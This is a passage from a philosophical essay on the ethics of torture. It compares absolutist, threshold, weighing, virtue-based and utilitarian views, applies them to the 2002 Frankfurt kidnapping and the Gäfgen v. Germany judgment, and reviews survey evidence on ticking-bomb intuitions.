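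Steinhoff does not think torture has to be likely to work to be permissible. He imagines a person under fire whose only weapon causes an attacker terrible pain every time but stops him only once in a million shots. Steinhoff can see no reason why the victim should not use it. Weighing the attacker's pain against a one-in-a-million chance of saving one life would forbid this, unless the pain counted for almost nothing. Steinhoff permits it because he ranks the innocent person's right to life above the aggressor's right not to suffer.

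But someone under fire can see who is shooting at her, whereas an interrogator may have the wrong man. Steinhoff replies that courts also punish innocent people by mistake, and nobody concludes that punishment is always wrong. The comparison is not very reassuring, because courts hold trials to reduce mistakes, and there is no time for a trial in a ticking-bomb case.

Step 2 is also open to question. Steinhoff says that most people would rather be tortured for a limited time than die, which suggests that *c* is less than 1 if we count only the captive's interests. If *c* were 0.5, weighing would permit torture even in the second row of the table. The legal philosopher David Luban is not sure that torture is a lesser evil than death. In a discussion published as the Carnegie Council's *Torture, Rights, and Values* (2008), he points out that people facing torture have killed themselves to escape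 it.

A member of the audience in that discussion put an argument like Steinhoff's to Luban: if a police officer may shoot a gunman dead to save a bystander, he may give the gunman a painful electric shock instead. Luban replied that a brief shock in the heat of the moment is not a central case of torture, which combines pain with helplessness, terror, humiliation and the breaking of the victim's will. So permission to shock a gunman does not automatically extend to shocking a man strapped to a chair. Steinhoff would answer that armies may shell soldiers in trenches who are defenceless because their guns cannot reach the attackers. But an army must stop when the soldiers surrender, and the two sides disagree about whether a bomber who stays silent has surrendered.

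Fried finds the self-defence argument powerful but thinks it would permit much more torture than Steinhoff wants. Steinhoff opposes torture warrants, partly because he thinks cases like Dirty Harry's are very rare. But in a war, thousands of captured officers, officials and scientists may have information that could save lives. If their side is fighting unjustly, they are in much the same position as the kidnapper in Dirty Harry's case.

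Fried also asks about the terrorist's innocent child. Steinhoff thinks a father may have his son waterboarded if a soldier will otherwise execute the boy, so he does not think torturing an innocent person is always wrong. He rejects torturing a child to make a terrorist talk, but only because there is no evidence that it would work better than torturing the terrorist himself. Fried imagines a terrorist who cannot feel pain but loves his child. Steinhoff would then need another reason to protect the child, which is hard to find because he is willing to sacrifice a few innocent people to save very many others.

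### Where the threshold lies

In *Torture Interrogation of Terrorists*, William Casebeer bases "a theory of exceptions" on Walzer's idea of a supreme emergency. Walzer thought that a state may deliberately kill innocent people in war only when nothing else will prevent an imminent danger to the existence of a nation or political community. Casebeer applies similar conditions to torture and adds that it must be an effective way to prevent the danger. A danger to a few hundred people would not be enough, so he would presumably forbid torture in most versions of the ticking-bomb case.

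Casebeer's threshold also depends on the method of interrogation. His scale runs from methods that he thinks do no lasting damage, such as hooding, loud noise or a short period without sleep, to broken bones and brain damage. He thinks the mildest methods might even be morally required to prevent a catastrophe, while only a supreme emergency could justify the severe ones. This is sensible in principle, but the study by Başoğlu and colleagues that Thaler cites suggests that people are bad at judging which methods are mild.

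Casebeer doubts real cases will meet his conditions, partly because intelligence good enough to show an attack is imminent will probably also suggest a way to stop it without torture. He also thinks courts, and perhaps an international body, would have to supervise any exception, because people in an emergency easily deceive themselves.

Skill raises a further problem for his theory. Wolfendale argues that effective torture requires training, and utilitarians would also want skilled torturers to avoid unnecessary pain. But virtue theorists object most strongly to skilled torturers, because a person whose craft is hurting others cannot live a complete human life. Training also links *p* and *c*, which looked independent in the numerical example. It may raise *p*, the chance of success, but it also raises *c*, the harm of torture, by creating a profession that will harm its members and probably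 many captives.

Any threshold raises the question of why it lies where it does. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, whom Vischer quotes in *Robert Vischer on Torture*, argued that once people accept one exception, they can only "haggle about" when else to allow torture. Vischer, a Catholic law professor, agrees and uses the point against torture. If people may torture a man who knows where a nuclear bomb is, he asks, what about a man who might know someone who knows? What if the bomb threatens only dozens of people, or the plot threatens a vital industry but no lives?

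Disagreement about where to set a threshold does not necessarily discredit it, since people also disagree about speed limits and the age of consent. A more troubling problem is that a small difference in numbers can reverse the verdict. If torture has a 10 per cent chance of success, a threshold of 1,000 expected lives saved is met when 10,000 people are in danger. The interrogator must not touch the captive if 9,990 people are near the bomb, but she may torture him if ten more arrive.

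Most threshold deontologists would reply that no exact number marks the boundary, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald men from others. That makes the threshold less arbitrary, but an interrogator close to it still has to decide, and she will also be guessing at the chance that torture will work. A frightened official could easily put that chance at 5 per cent or at 20 per cent. With 10,000 people in danger, the first estimate gives 500 expected lives saved and the second gives 2,000.

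Officials may also decide to treat a small chance as a large one. In the Carnegie Council discussion, Luban recalls the journalist Ron Suskind's account of how Dick Cheney, then the American vice-president, responded to evidence that al-Qaeda was trying to get nuclear weapons. Cheney reportedly said that even a 1 per cent chance had to be treated as a certainty. This rule would raise the expected saving in the second row of the table from one life to 100. Luban objects that such a policy turns every case into a ticking-bomb case.

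Strict priority avoids these numbers, but it still needs a sharp line between torture and lesser cruelty, which McMahan thinks is awkward for absolutists.

Vischer draws on the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr for a different defence of a fixed rule. Niebuhr distrusted rigid rules but also thought that people are deeply sinful and biased in their own favour. His followers conclude that even if an exception would sometimes be right, nobody can be trusted to identify it. Like Reid's warning about bias, this supports a ban in practice.

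### Overridden or overtopped

Steinhoff thinks a justified torturer has done nothing wrong, while Casebeer thinks she still has dirty hands. In *Torture and Moral Integrity*, Kramer explains the disagreement by distinguishing two things that can happen to a duty.

Kramer calls a duty "overridden" when something cancels or suspends it, much as a threat disables a promise in the holists' example. He calls it "overtopped" when it conflicts with a more important duty but remains fully in force. For example, someone who breaks a lunch appointment to help an injured pedestrian does the best thing but still owes the friend an apology.

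Kramer thinks the duty not to torture can be overtopped (outweighed) but never overridden (cancelled). In an extreme emergency, torture might therefore be both "morally optimal", meaning the best choice available, and morally wrong. The torturer would have committed the lesser of two wrongs and would owe the victim a remedy. Kramer thinks a utilitarian cannot explain why the torturer owes this remedy. A utilitarian might recommend an apology or compensation to make people feel better, but not to right a wrong, because in her view the torturer did nothing wrong.

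Kramer calls the ban on torture absolute, but only in a weak sense. A weakly absolute duty binds everyone in every possible case, although a weightier duty may sometimes conflict with it. A strongly absolute duty also outweighs every duty that could conflict with it. In the numerical example, Kramer's advice would match the threshold column, but he would still call torture wrong in every row.

This also changes what a threshold means. The legal philosopher Michael Moore believes that once the threshold is passed, the duty not to torture no longer binds, so an official who tortures a terrorist to prevent a catastrophe has done no wrong and should not face legal sanctions. Kramer thinks passing the threshold changes only which choice is best, and that the official has still committed a serious wrong to which the law should respond. In his view, that response need not always be a criminal trial,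 and it might sometimes penalize the government agency instead of the individual. Both men accept that the threshold has no exact location.

Kramer's view makes the threshold less abrupt, since torture does not suddenly become innocent when ten more people are in danger. But the interrogator's choice still changes at that point. A person can also owe someone a remedy without having wronged him. In Joel Feinberg's example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. He should pay the owner, but many people would say he did nothing wrong. So owing a tortured captive a remedy does not prove that torturing him was wrong. Kramer also needs his separate argument that the torturer's domination of a captive is wrong whatever the captive has done.

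Fried reaches a similar position, though he and his father had earlier defended an absolute ban in *Because It Is Wrong*. His review of Steinhoff recommends "threshold absolutism". He now accepts that torture may be excusable in a few exceptional cases, and even describes it as possibly justified by self-defence, but he insists that it remains wrong. He thinks officials should have to ask for pardon afterwards and should never receive permission in advance.

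### Who sets the order?

Geisler and John Paul II trace the moral order to God, which will not persuade an unbeliever. David Rodin, an Oxford philosopher, looks for a secular authority in the values of a political community. In the 2008 lecture to which Luban was responding, Rodin argues that rights protect almost every captive from torture. He accepts that in theory a guilty bomber might lose his right not to be tortured, as an attacker loses his right not to be killed, though he doubts that this ever happens in practice. For such a case he offers another argument:

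1. Officials get their authority from the community, along with their duty to protect it.
2. The community's deepest values limit both that authority and that duty.
3. Liberal societies are committed to rejecting torture.
4. So officials have neither the authority nor the duty to torture, even to save lives.

Rodin illustrates step 2 with a police officer who could lock up a dangerous criminal by violating due process. Although this would make people safer, the officer has no duty to do it, because the community values fair trials. If Rodin is right, Walzer's politician was wrong to think that his duty to protect people required him to order torture.

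Rodin argues that communities let their members die for the sake of a value all the time, incredible as that may seem. People in an English village may reject a new motorway to protect the countryside, knowing that motorways are safer than country roads and that some drivers will die as a result. He adds that roughly 43,000 people were dying each year on American roads, and that lower speed limits would have saved many of them. The risk of dying because officials refused to torture a terrorist is tiny by comparison.

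Luban agrees that torture should be banned but doubts step 3. Rodin had cited a poll in which 59 per cent of Americans opposed torturing known terrorists, even ones with information about future attacks. Luban answers with a poll from the same year in which about half thought torture should often or sometimes be used against terrorist suspects. Government lawyers had also interpreted US treaty commitments very narrowly. More fundamentally, Luban thinks people do not know what they are committed to until they consider hard cases. The ticking-bomb case is an attempt to make them admit that they never meant to rule out torture completely.

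A questioner in the audience raised the deeper problem that a community's values may be wrong. If a society valued safety above everything else, Rodin's argument would seem to give its officials authority to torture. Rodin replied that the rejection of torture is more than a preference, because it follows from the value that liberal societies place on human dignity and liberty, and many other legal protections depend on it. This is a better foundation than opinion polls, but it means that the argument rests mostly on the reasons for the value rather than on the community's acceptance of it.

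Rodin's motorway example has a similar limit. He says it is reasonable to accept the harm a ban on torture might allow because the risk to each person is very small. The risk would not be small for people in a city facing a probable nuclear attack. His argument therefore supports a ban in practice better than a ban in principle, and it applies more clearly to officials than to a private citizen who catches the bomber.

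Torrente doubts that philosophers will ever agree on how to rank the values. He argues that they begin with different definitions of torture, different beliefs about the facts and different moral methods, so they are hardly answering the same question. In the meantime, the decision falls to whoever has the power to make it, which in American security policy means the president and his staff. This is a reason to settle the rules publicly before an emergency, but it does not show that all possible rankings are equally good.

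### What comes first

Even people who rank torture as the worst evil can disagree about what that ranking requires. Opinio Juris' *Is Torture Always Wrong?* (2011) describes a challenge to absolutists from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, himself a critic of torture. Waldron asks whether, if torture is so terrible, we should commit one act of it to prevent a hundred, a thousand or a million just like it.

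If torturing one person would prevent the torture of others, someone whose first priority is to reduce the amount of torture in the world has to approve it, while someone whose first priority is never to torture anyone has to reject it, as Charles Fried does, however many others it would spare.

Whether a ranking of values permits torture depends on what it ranks first. Steinhoff ranks the rights of the innocent above those of the guilty, so he permits torture to save one child. A virtue ethicist could instead forbid torture by ranking the avoidance of cruelty above every other aim, but she would still have to explain why avoiding cruelty ranks above saving the child.

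## A real case: the Frankfurt kidnapping of 2002

In the autumn of 2002, a senior German police officer believed that a kidnapped child might be dying and that a man in police custody knew where the child was. *Gäfgen v. Germany* (European Court of Human Rights, 2010) sets out the facts and summarises the German courts' decisions.

### The kidnapping and the threat

On 27 September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, lured eleven-year-old Jakob von Metzler into his flat in Frankfurt by pretending that the boy's sister had left a jacket there. He suffocated Jakob and hid the body under a jetty at a pond about an hour's drive away. He left a note at the parents' home demanding a million euros and promising that they would see their son again.

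Gäfgen collected the ransom at a tram station at about 1 a.m. on 30 September. The police watched him from then on and arrested him at Frankfurt airport that afternoon. In his flat they found half of the money and a note about planning the crime. Gäfgen first suggested that another kidnapper had the boy. Late that night, after half an hour with a lawyer, he named two men and said they had hidden Jakob in a hut by a lake.

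Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, feared that Jakob had no food and was out in the cold. That evening, and twice more the next morning, he ordered his staff to use pain to make Gäfgen talk. His heads of department resisted, and proposed questioning Gäfgen further and confronting him with Jakob's family. Early on 1 October, Daschner told a detective, Ennigkeit, to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain and, if necessary, to inflict it.

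Ennigkeit told Gäfgen that a specially trained officer was coming by helicopter and would cause him intolerable pain without leaving traces. Daschner meant to carry out the threat. He had sent an officer to get a "truth serum", and a police doctor had agreed to supervise. After about ten minutes, Gäfgen revealed where he had hidden the body. He later alleged that Ennigkeit had also hit him and threatened him with sexual abuse, but neither the German courts nor the European court found this proven.

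Daschner wrote a note for the police file the same day, describing what he had done. He wrote that Jakob's life had been in great danger, if the boy was still alive, and that the only aim of the threat was to save him. Gäfgen claimed that the police already knew Jakob was dead. The European court did not accept this and found that the officers believed they might save the boy's life.

### The German verdicts

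The Frankfurt Regional Court excluded everything Gäfgen had told investigators but admitted the body and the other physical evidence that his statements had led to. He confessed again at his trial, and on 28 July 2003 the court convicted him of murder and sentenced him to life imprisonment.

On 20 December 2004 the same court convicted Ennigkeit of coercion and Daschner of inciting him to commit it. Steinhoff explains that the German defence of necessity justifies an otherwise illegal act if the act is an adequate way to avert a danger and protects an interest that substantially outweighs the one it harms. The court rejected this defence because the officers' method violated human dignity, which the German constitution protects absolutely, without balancing it against other interests.

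The sentences, however, were very light. The court cautioned both men and imposed suspended fines of 3,600 euros on Ennigkeit and 10,800 euros on Daschner. It took into account that they had cared only about saving Jakob, that they were exhausted and under extreme pressure, and that Daschner had openly recorded his order. The court also weighed against them that Daschner had not acted on impulse and that the threat could have wrecked the murder case. The outcome is close to what Steinhoff recommends, since he wants torture to remain illegal but thinks courts could excuse it or punish it leniently in a real emergency.

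### The European judgment

Gäfgen complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had violated Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. In its judgment of 1 June 2010, the court's Grand Chamber accepted that a threat of torture can itself amount to torture, because torture includes mental suffering. The threat against Gäfgen was deliberate and caused him considerable fear and anguish while he was in custody and apparently handcuffed. But it lasted only about ten minutes, and he produced no medical evidence of lasting psychological harm. The judges classed the threat as inhuman treatment that was not cruel enough to be torture.

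This classification did not allow an exception, because Article 3, unlike the United Nations convention, bans inhuman treatment as absolutely as torture. The judges accepted that the officers were trying to save a child, but held that no one may inflict such treatment "even in circumstances where the life of an individual is at risk". Germany had a duty to protect Jakob's life, but in the court's view this duty did not oblige it to use inhuman treatment. Ast notes in *The Gäfgen Judgment of the European Court of Human Rights* that people in Germany and around the world disagree about whether the ban on torture allows exceptions.

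The German courts had already acknowledged that the threat violated Article 3. In 2008 a smaller chamber of the European court decided that this acknowledgement and the officers' convictions were sufficient redress. The Grand Chamber disagreed by eleven votes to six. It called the fines "almost token" and thought they would not deter other officers. It also criticised Germany for later appointing Daschner head of another police authority, and for leaving Gäfgen's claim for compensation undecided for more than three years.

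By the same majority the European Court of Human Rights found that Gäfgen's trial had been fair, because his conviction rested on the confession he made in court. Three judges agreed that Germany had violated Article 3 but doubted that heavier sentences would do much to deter anyone. They thought the best remedy would have been to exclude the physical evidence from Gäfgen's trial.

### What each approach would have told Daschner

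Suppose Daschner had asked for advice early on 1 October about whether to have Gäfgen tortured if he stayed silent. Daschner knew about the ransom, the planning note and Gäfgen's changing stories, but not whether Jakob was alive.

A virtue-based absolutist such as Reid would judge Daschner's proposal only by what it would do to Gäfgen. Daschner proposed to make a captive suffer severely, against his will and not for his own good, so the absolutist would reject the proposal. Better odds of finding Jakob would not change this judgment. It would change only if the description of the act changed, for example if the method turned out to be merely unpleasant.

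Virtue ethicists who believe in tragic dilemmas would first ask whether Daschner was in one. His heads of department had suggested two other things to try, so torture would have been premature. If both had failed and time was running out, Hursthouse's definition would not settle what he should do. Curzer might say that duty then required torture, provided that one child's death is the kind of disaster Curzer has in mind. De Wijze would want Daschner to face criminal charges afterwards, as he did.

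A particularist would want to know as much as possible about the situation. Gäfgen's wish to keep silent probably counted for nothing, since he was concealing a child he had kidnapped, but his pain would still count against torturing him. Particularists could reasonably decide either way, and almost any new fact might change their minds, such as evidence that Gäfgen had only collected the money for somebody else. Those who treat "never torture" as a practical guide would tell Daschner to follow it, because he was exhausted and losing patience with his staff.

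Because one life was at stake, someone who weighs everything on a single scale would permit torture only if the probability of saving Jakob exceeded the weight of torture, measured in lives. If torture counts as heavily as five deaths, even certain success would not justify it. If it counts as half a death, Daschner needed a better than even chance of saving him.

On a threshold view, whether torture is permissible depends mainly on how many people are in danger. One child is far below a threshold of 1,000 expected lives, and Jakob's death would not have been a supreme emergency in Casebeer's sense, so Daschner was obliged to refuse to use torture even if it was sure to work. The verdict would be different if thousands of people were in danger.

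If values are ranked in strict priority, the answer depends on which comes first. If never torturing comes first, Daschner had to refuse, and he needed to know only that the act was torture. Steinhoff, who puts the innocent before the guilty, would permit torture even if it was unlikely to work, but not if Gäfgen was innocent or the police had another way to save Jakob. The case closely resembles his example from *Dirty Harry*. He writes that the girl is rescued, but in the film the police find her dead.

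### Is the threat itself vicious?

In the usual ticking-bomb case the interrogator tortures the captive, but in Frankfurt the threat of torture was enough to make Gäfgen talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on torture treats such a threat as coercion. A man who hands his wallet to an armed robber still makes a rational decision, and on this view Gäfgen did too. Torture begins when coercion has failed or when the torturer does not try it.

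An absolutist therefore has to explain what was wrong with the threat. One answer is that Ennigkeit intended to terrify Gäfgen, since the threat could work only by frightening him. If the terror was severe enough, the threat was vicious for the same reason that torture is. But the European court found that Gäfgen's suffering fell short of torture, so this answer may fail.

A better answer is that Daschner had already decided to have Gäfgen tortured if he stayed silent. In Teichmann's account, Anscombe's just person does not even consider torturing someone, whereas Daschner had arranged for a doctor to attend. His order would have been vicious even if the threat had not frightened Gäfgen. This answer does not cover a pure bluff by an officer who would never torture anyone. An absolutist could treat a mild bluff as a kind of lie, like telling a captive that his accomplices have already confessed.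 German law is stricter, since it forbids both deceiving suspects under interrogation and making illegal threats.

Other approaches can treat a threat as a lesser wrong. Someone who counts torture as half a death might count ten minutes of fear as a twentieth of a death. The table uses these two weights and assumes that the police mean the threat.

| Approach | Torturing Gäfgen | Threatening him | Does Jakob's chance of being alive matter? |
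|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue-based absolutism | forbids | forbids | no |
| Virtue ethics with tragic dilemmas | forbids while other methods remain | forbids while other methods remain | yes |
| Particularism | depends on the whole case | depends on the whole case | yes |
| Weighing | permits if the chance of saving him is above 50 per cent | permits if the chance is above 5 per cent | yes |
| Threshold of 1,000 lives | forbids | forbids, unless threats have a much lower threshold | no, with one life at stake |
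| Strict priority for not torturing | forbids | depends on whether the threat counts as torture | no |
| Strict priority for the innocent | permits if nothing else will save him | permits if nothing else will save him | only if he is known to be dead |

### Guessing the odds

The Frankfurt case met only some of Allhoff's six conditions for the ticking-bomb case. Gäfgen was responsible for the crime, he knew where Jakob was, and he told the truth. But he talked without being tortured, the police had other methods left to try, and nothing he said could save the boy. On the morning of 1 October, the police had good evidence that Gäfgen was involved but could only guess whether most of the other conditions held.

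Letwin (2022), in *A Utilitarian Account of Article 3 ECHR*, lists five things they did not know:

1. whether Gäfgen knew where Jakob was
2. whether Jakob was still alive
3. whether he would die if they did nothing, since Gäfgen had said that accomplices were holding him
4. whether further questioning or investigation would have found him
5. whether a threat would make Gäfgen talk

The first doubt was fairly small, given the ransom and the planning note, but the others were serious.

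Someone who weighs has to combine all these doubts into one number. Suppose Daschner put the chance that Jakob was alive at 50 per cent, the chance that Gäfgen knew where he was at 90 per cent, and the chance that a threat would make him tell the truth at 60 per cent. Suppose he also saw an 80 per cent chance of reaching the boy in time and a 70 per cent chance that nothing else would save him. If each estimate assumes that the earlier ones hold, the chance that the threat would save Jakob is:

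0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.15

That is enough to justify the threat if the threat counts as a twentieth of a death, but not enough to justify torture if torture counts as half of one. If Daschner had put the chance that Jakob was alive at only 10 per cent, the result would be about 0.03, too low to justify even the threat. These figures are invented, and Daschner would have had to invent his own as well.

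Jakob was already dead, so the threat could not have saved him. This does not prove that Daschner was wrong to make it, because he could act only on the information he had at the time. Gäfgen's quick and truthful answer does not prove that Daschner was right, either. Absolutists and those who set a high threshold for permitting torture can avoid estimating the odds in a case like this, which makes their rules easier to follow under pressure but does not show that they are right.

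### A utilitarian defence of the absolute ban

Utilitarians might be expected to side with Daschner, since ten minutes of fear seems a small price for even a modest chance of saving a child. Letwin is a utilitarian, but he thinks the European court was right to allow no exceptions. He defends indirect utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one with the best results but people should not usually decide what to do by calculating results. They should follow the principles that would do the most good if people widely accepted them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

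1. A right not to be tortured that had an open-ended list of exceptions would do great harm, because people in an emergency would find exceptions too easily.
2. That leaves an absolute right, or a right with a few narrow exceptions.
3. Nobody can tell which of these would have better results. An absolute right might allow a terrorist attack to succeed, while narrow exceptions might lead to widespread torture.
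4. So a utilitarian may choose to treat the moral right as absolute.
5. The case for an absolute legal ban is stronger, because legalising torture would corrupt institutions, and European states have the resources to investigate crimes without it.
6. So European law should ban torture absolutely.

Under Step 4, utilitarians may be absolutists but don't have to be, as Letwin admits. He also denies that there is an absolute moral right against inhuman treatment, which is how the court classified the threat to Gäfgen. A very poor state, for example, might be justified in holding dangerous criminals in inhuman conditions if it could afford nothing better. Letwin thinks European law should nevertheless ban inhuman treatment absolutely, because European states have enough money and police to manage without it. His theory therefore allows that a threat like Daschner's could be morally right even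 though the law should forbid it.

Letwin doubts that this particular threat was right, given how little the police knew, but he relies more on what would happen if such threats became a rule. He considers a narrow rule that would require the police to threaten a kidnapper with torture if they knew beyond reasonable doubt that he had put a child in grave danger and had information that would save the child, and if the threat was likely to work. Letwin predicts that officers would abuse even this rule and that courts would find it hard to confine, because the same reasoning could allow soldiers or doctors to make such threats, or allow threats against an innocent person who knows something.

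Letwin also argues that the rule would defeat itself. If everyone knew that the police had to threaten torture but were not allowed to carry it out, suspects would ignore the threats. To keep people afraid, the police would have to torture someone occasionally or mislead the public about whether they did. This is his best objection, because it holds even if officers never misjudge a case.

These arguments are against a duty to threaten suspects. Daschner's defenders need only a permission, though most of the same problems would arise. The arguments apply less clearly to the German court's decision to convict the officers but barely punish them, since that gave nobody permission in advance. However, an officer in a later case might expect equally lenient treatment, and the European court criticized the fines for this reason.

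Letwin also makes a utilitarian version of the argument from character. He calls torture "a paradigmatically vicious act" and thinks it makes torturers more likely to treat other people badly later. The damage to character matters to him because of these effects, whereas for Reid, Daschner's order would have been vicious even if Daschner had retired the next day and never harmed anyone.

The European court and Letwin therefore support the same rule for different reasons. The court holds that the right itself rules out any balancing of interests. Letwin supports the rule because he expects it to have better effects than the alternatives, so good evidence that narrow exceptions saved lives and did not spread would give him a reason to abandon the rule.

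## Can either framework settle the question?

Followers of the different approaches would have given Daschner conflicting advice, and each could have explained why. But to settle the question of torture, a theory would have to produce a verdict, support it with reasons that an opponent could accept without first adopting the theory, and produce the same verdict when someone describes the same facts differently.

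Virtue-based absolutism gives a clear verdict in the ticking-bomb case, but its reasons are less widely shared, because Curzer and others deny that people must always avoid acting viciously. Its verdicts also depend on how "torture" is defined. Two absolutists can agree on everything guards did to deprive a prisoner of sleep and still disagree about whether it was forbidden, because only one of them calls it torture.

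A particularist gives no verdict until she has considered the whole case, and another particularist may judge it differently. People who rank values reach verdicts, but they disagree about the ranking. Their verdicts can also depend on how an act is described, because torturing one person to spare ten others from torture counts both as preventing torture and as committing it.

Defenders of torture often try to break this deadlock with the ticking-bomb case. They argue that if torture is obviously right in that case, any theory that forbids it there must be false.

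### Is the ticking-bomb case good evidence?

Allhoff thinks moral theories have to fit our judgements about cases, including very strange ones. Some critics object that the ticking-bomb case is imaginary. He replies that thought experiments about human cloning are imaginary too, and that some of them may soon come true. Other critics object that the case is too unlikely. He replies that every exact state of affairs is extremely unlikely, and that nobody can draw a principled line between possibilities that matter and those that are too remote.

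The point about likelihood is weak. Every exact order of a shuffled pack of cards is improbable, but the pack is still far more likely to come out jumbled than sorted by suit. A critic also does not need a sharp line between ordinary and unusual cases. She can say that people learn to judge from ordinary cases, and that their judgement becomes less reliable the less a case resembles those.

Allhoff is more persuasive when he points out that opponents of torture use strange cases themselves. Deontologists reject consequentialism partly because it seems to let a surgeon kill one patient and give his organs to five others. Foot and Charles Fried both relied on cases like this, though surgeons do not face such choices. Absolutists cannot fairly use imaginary cases against their opponents and then refuse to discuss the one that challenges their own view.

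Imaginary cases also help by leaving out distractions. McMahan's *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a philosopher who wants to know whether intentions affect what is morally permissible. She can imagine two people who make the same movements with the same results, except that one intends a harm the other only foresees. Two real events would differ in many other ways, any of which might influence our judgement.

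McMahan was replying to Albie Sachs, a South African judge whom the security police had tortured for opposing apartheid. Sachs thought it "horrific" to discuss torture through made-up situations, and he stayed away from the other speakers' sessions at a conference on torture. He described how the police poured water on him when he collapsed and forced his eyes open with their fingers. McMahan thinks this description moves us because Sachs was innocent and the regime was unjust, and that it would move us just as much in a novel. He reacts quite differently to a case he asks us to imagine, in which the same words come from one of the regime's jailers. Someone had beaten the jailer and kept him awake to find the keys to cells where his colleagues were torturing prisoners.

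The example shows that true stories, like invented ones, can mislead. But Sachs's story is much closer to what usually happens than the jailer's is. McMahan himself says that governments have used torture almost entirely on innocent people and for unjust ends.

McMahan thinks the ticking-bomb case misleads people in one way, because so many lives are at stake that they assume the number is what justifies the torture. He therefore imagines a captured terrorist who has ordered his men to torture one innocent person at a secret location. Only torture will make the terrorist reveal the location, and it would have to be worse than what his men are doing to their victim. McMahan thinks torturing him could still be permissible, because he is to blame for the fact that someone must suffer, and so in justice he should be the one who does.

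Someone who simply weighs harms would allow torture to save a city but would have to forbid it here. McMahan, like Steinhoff, would allow it in both cases. So even if everybody agreed that the police may torture the bomber, that would not show which theory was right.

### What the story leaves out

Henry Shue, an American philosopher, accepted in his article *Torture* (1978) that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like the ticking bomb. But he also warned that "artificial cases make bad ethics", a remark Kleinig quotes in *Ticking Bombs and Torture Warrants*. In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), Shue explains that the story differs from reality by adding convenient features, such as a captive who is certainly the right man and who quickly tells the truth. It also omits inconvenient ones, above all the organisation that has to train torturers and keep them ready.

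Luban makes a similar complaint in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005). In the ticking-bomb story, a decent official reluctantly makes a single exception. People who approve of that exception may not notice that, in practice, they would be approving a permanent institution with its own staff and habits.

These are good reasons not to base a policy on the story, and McMahan accepts that conclusion. But they don't settle whether the official in the story acts rightly. Luban goes further in *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb* (2009). He draws on Bernard Williams's idea that some situations are so monstrous that we cannot expect moral reasoning to give an answer. If the ticking-bomb case is one of these, our intuitions about it can neither refute nor support absolutism, yet absolutists claim to know what the interrogator should do.

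In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe distrusted arguments from improbable situations. She wrote that the point of considering them seems to be to get someone to decide, hypothetically, to do something bad. She thought this makes people readier to consent to similar acts, or to praise others for them, when circumstances are nowhere near as desperate.

Israel's experience gives her some support. In 1987, the Israeli government accepted the report of the official Landau Commission, which used the ticking-bomb argument to defend what it called "moderate physical pressure". According to Kleinig, this led to almost routine torture of terrorist suspects until the High Court ruled against it in 1999. Jarrett (2014) notes in *People's support for torture in "ticking time bomb scenarios"* that the CIA also used the scenario to defend its interrogations.

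Neither example proves that the story led anyone to torture, since officials who already wanted to torture would have looked for a respectable argument. A sound argument can also be dangerous. Anscombe's warning is a good reason not to teach the case to interrogators, but it does not settle whether torture would be wrong in that case.

### How people judge such cases

Allhoff presumes that everyone, except perhaps followers of Kant, thinks torture is permissible in the ticking-bomb case. In April 2021, Hassner asked 1,031 American adults about a case of this kind, in which a suspect has information about a coming terrorist attack and refuses to share it (*Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture*, 2022). All of them read that he would be more likely to cooperate if the CIA kept him awake. Some also read that he would probably only confirm what the CIA suspected, that the interrogation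 might last a month, or both.

| What people read | Share in favour of keeping him awake |
|---|---|
| Basic story only | 76% |
| He will probably only confirm suspicions | 74% |
| The interrogation might last a month | 60% |
| Both of these | 64% |

Hassner deliberately made the basic story favourable to torture by stating doubtful things as facts and choosing a method that people object to less than others. In earlier surveys, support for torture was usually between 30 and 50 per cent. Even with the favourable story, nearly a quarter of the people who read only that version said no, and not all of them can have been Kantians. Some might have changed their minds if Hassner had added the rest of Allhoff's conditions. Some of those who said yes might have rejected anything harsher than keeping the man awake.

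In a second survey, of 1,116 people, Hassner gave everyone the information about duration in stages, and support fell by 30 per cent. He found that people turned against long interrogations because they thought them cruel, not because they expected them to fail. This suggests that cruelty matters to people much as virtue ethicists say it does. But those who accepted a short interrogation and rejected a long one treated cruelty as a matter of degree, not as something that rules out an act from the start.

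In *The Ticking Time Bomb*, Spino and Cummins (2014) tested the story's hidden assumptions by giving different versions of it to hundreds of people online. As Jarrett reports, people supported torture less when they read that it probably would not work or that other methods were available. They supported it more when they read that the suspect was a terrorist or had planted the bomb himself, although these details did not make them think he was more likely to know something useful. The researchers concluded that people often approve of torture as a punishment.

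A psychologist writing for Nieman Watchdog reached the same conclusion from his own experiments. He found that people mostly consider whether the captive is a bad man who deserves to suffer, and that the chance of getting useful information matters much less to them.

If this is right, many people who say that torture is permissible in the ticking-bomb case are not weighing one man's pain against many lives, even if that is how they defend their answer. But McMahan would also expect them to care whether the captive planted the bomb, because he thinks guilt makes the captive liable to be tortured. To distinguish his explanation from a desire to punish, researchers need to ask about a captive who is guilty of something else. Spino and Cummins came close to this when they told people only that the suspect was a terrorist. Support for torture still rose, which fits a desire to punish better than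 McMahan's explanation, because being a terrorist does not by itself make a man responsible for this particular bomb.

Surveys cannot show whether torture is right or wrong, because a majority can be mistaken, but they can show whether a judgement is as universal as a philosopher claims and whether it depends on things that should not matter. In Hassner's first survey, 92 per cent of Republicans who read the basic story supported keeping the man awake, compared with 67 per cent of Democrats. Either group might be right, but a judgement that varies so much with political party is unlikely to be self-evident.

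### Separation of cases

Allhoff does not want his argument to depend on any one moral theory. He uses a form of reasoning that he calls separation of cases:

1. P or Q is true.
2. If P is true, then R is true.
3. If Q is true, then R is true.
4. So R is true.

His model is Judith Jarvis Thomson's article *A Defense of Abortion* (1971). Thomson grants, for the sake of argument, that a fetus is a person, and argues that abortion can still be permissible. If she is right, people who think abortion is permissible if a fetus is not a person can accept abortion without deciding whether a fetus is a person.

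Allhoff argues that if one of any number of moral theories is true, and all of them permit torture in the ticking-bomb case, then torture is permissible in that case. Nobody has to work out which theory is true. He considers utilitarianism, non-Kantian deontology, virtue ethics, social contract theory, pluralism such as Ross's, and particularism, and argues that each could permit torture in this case.

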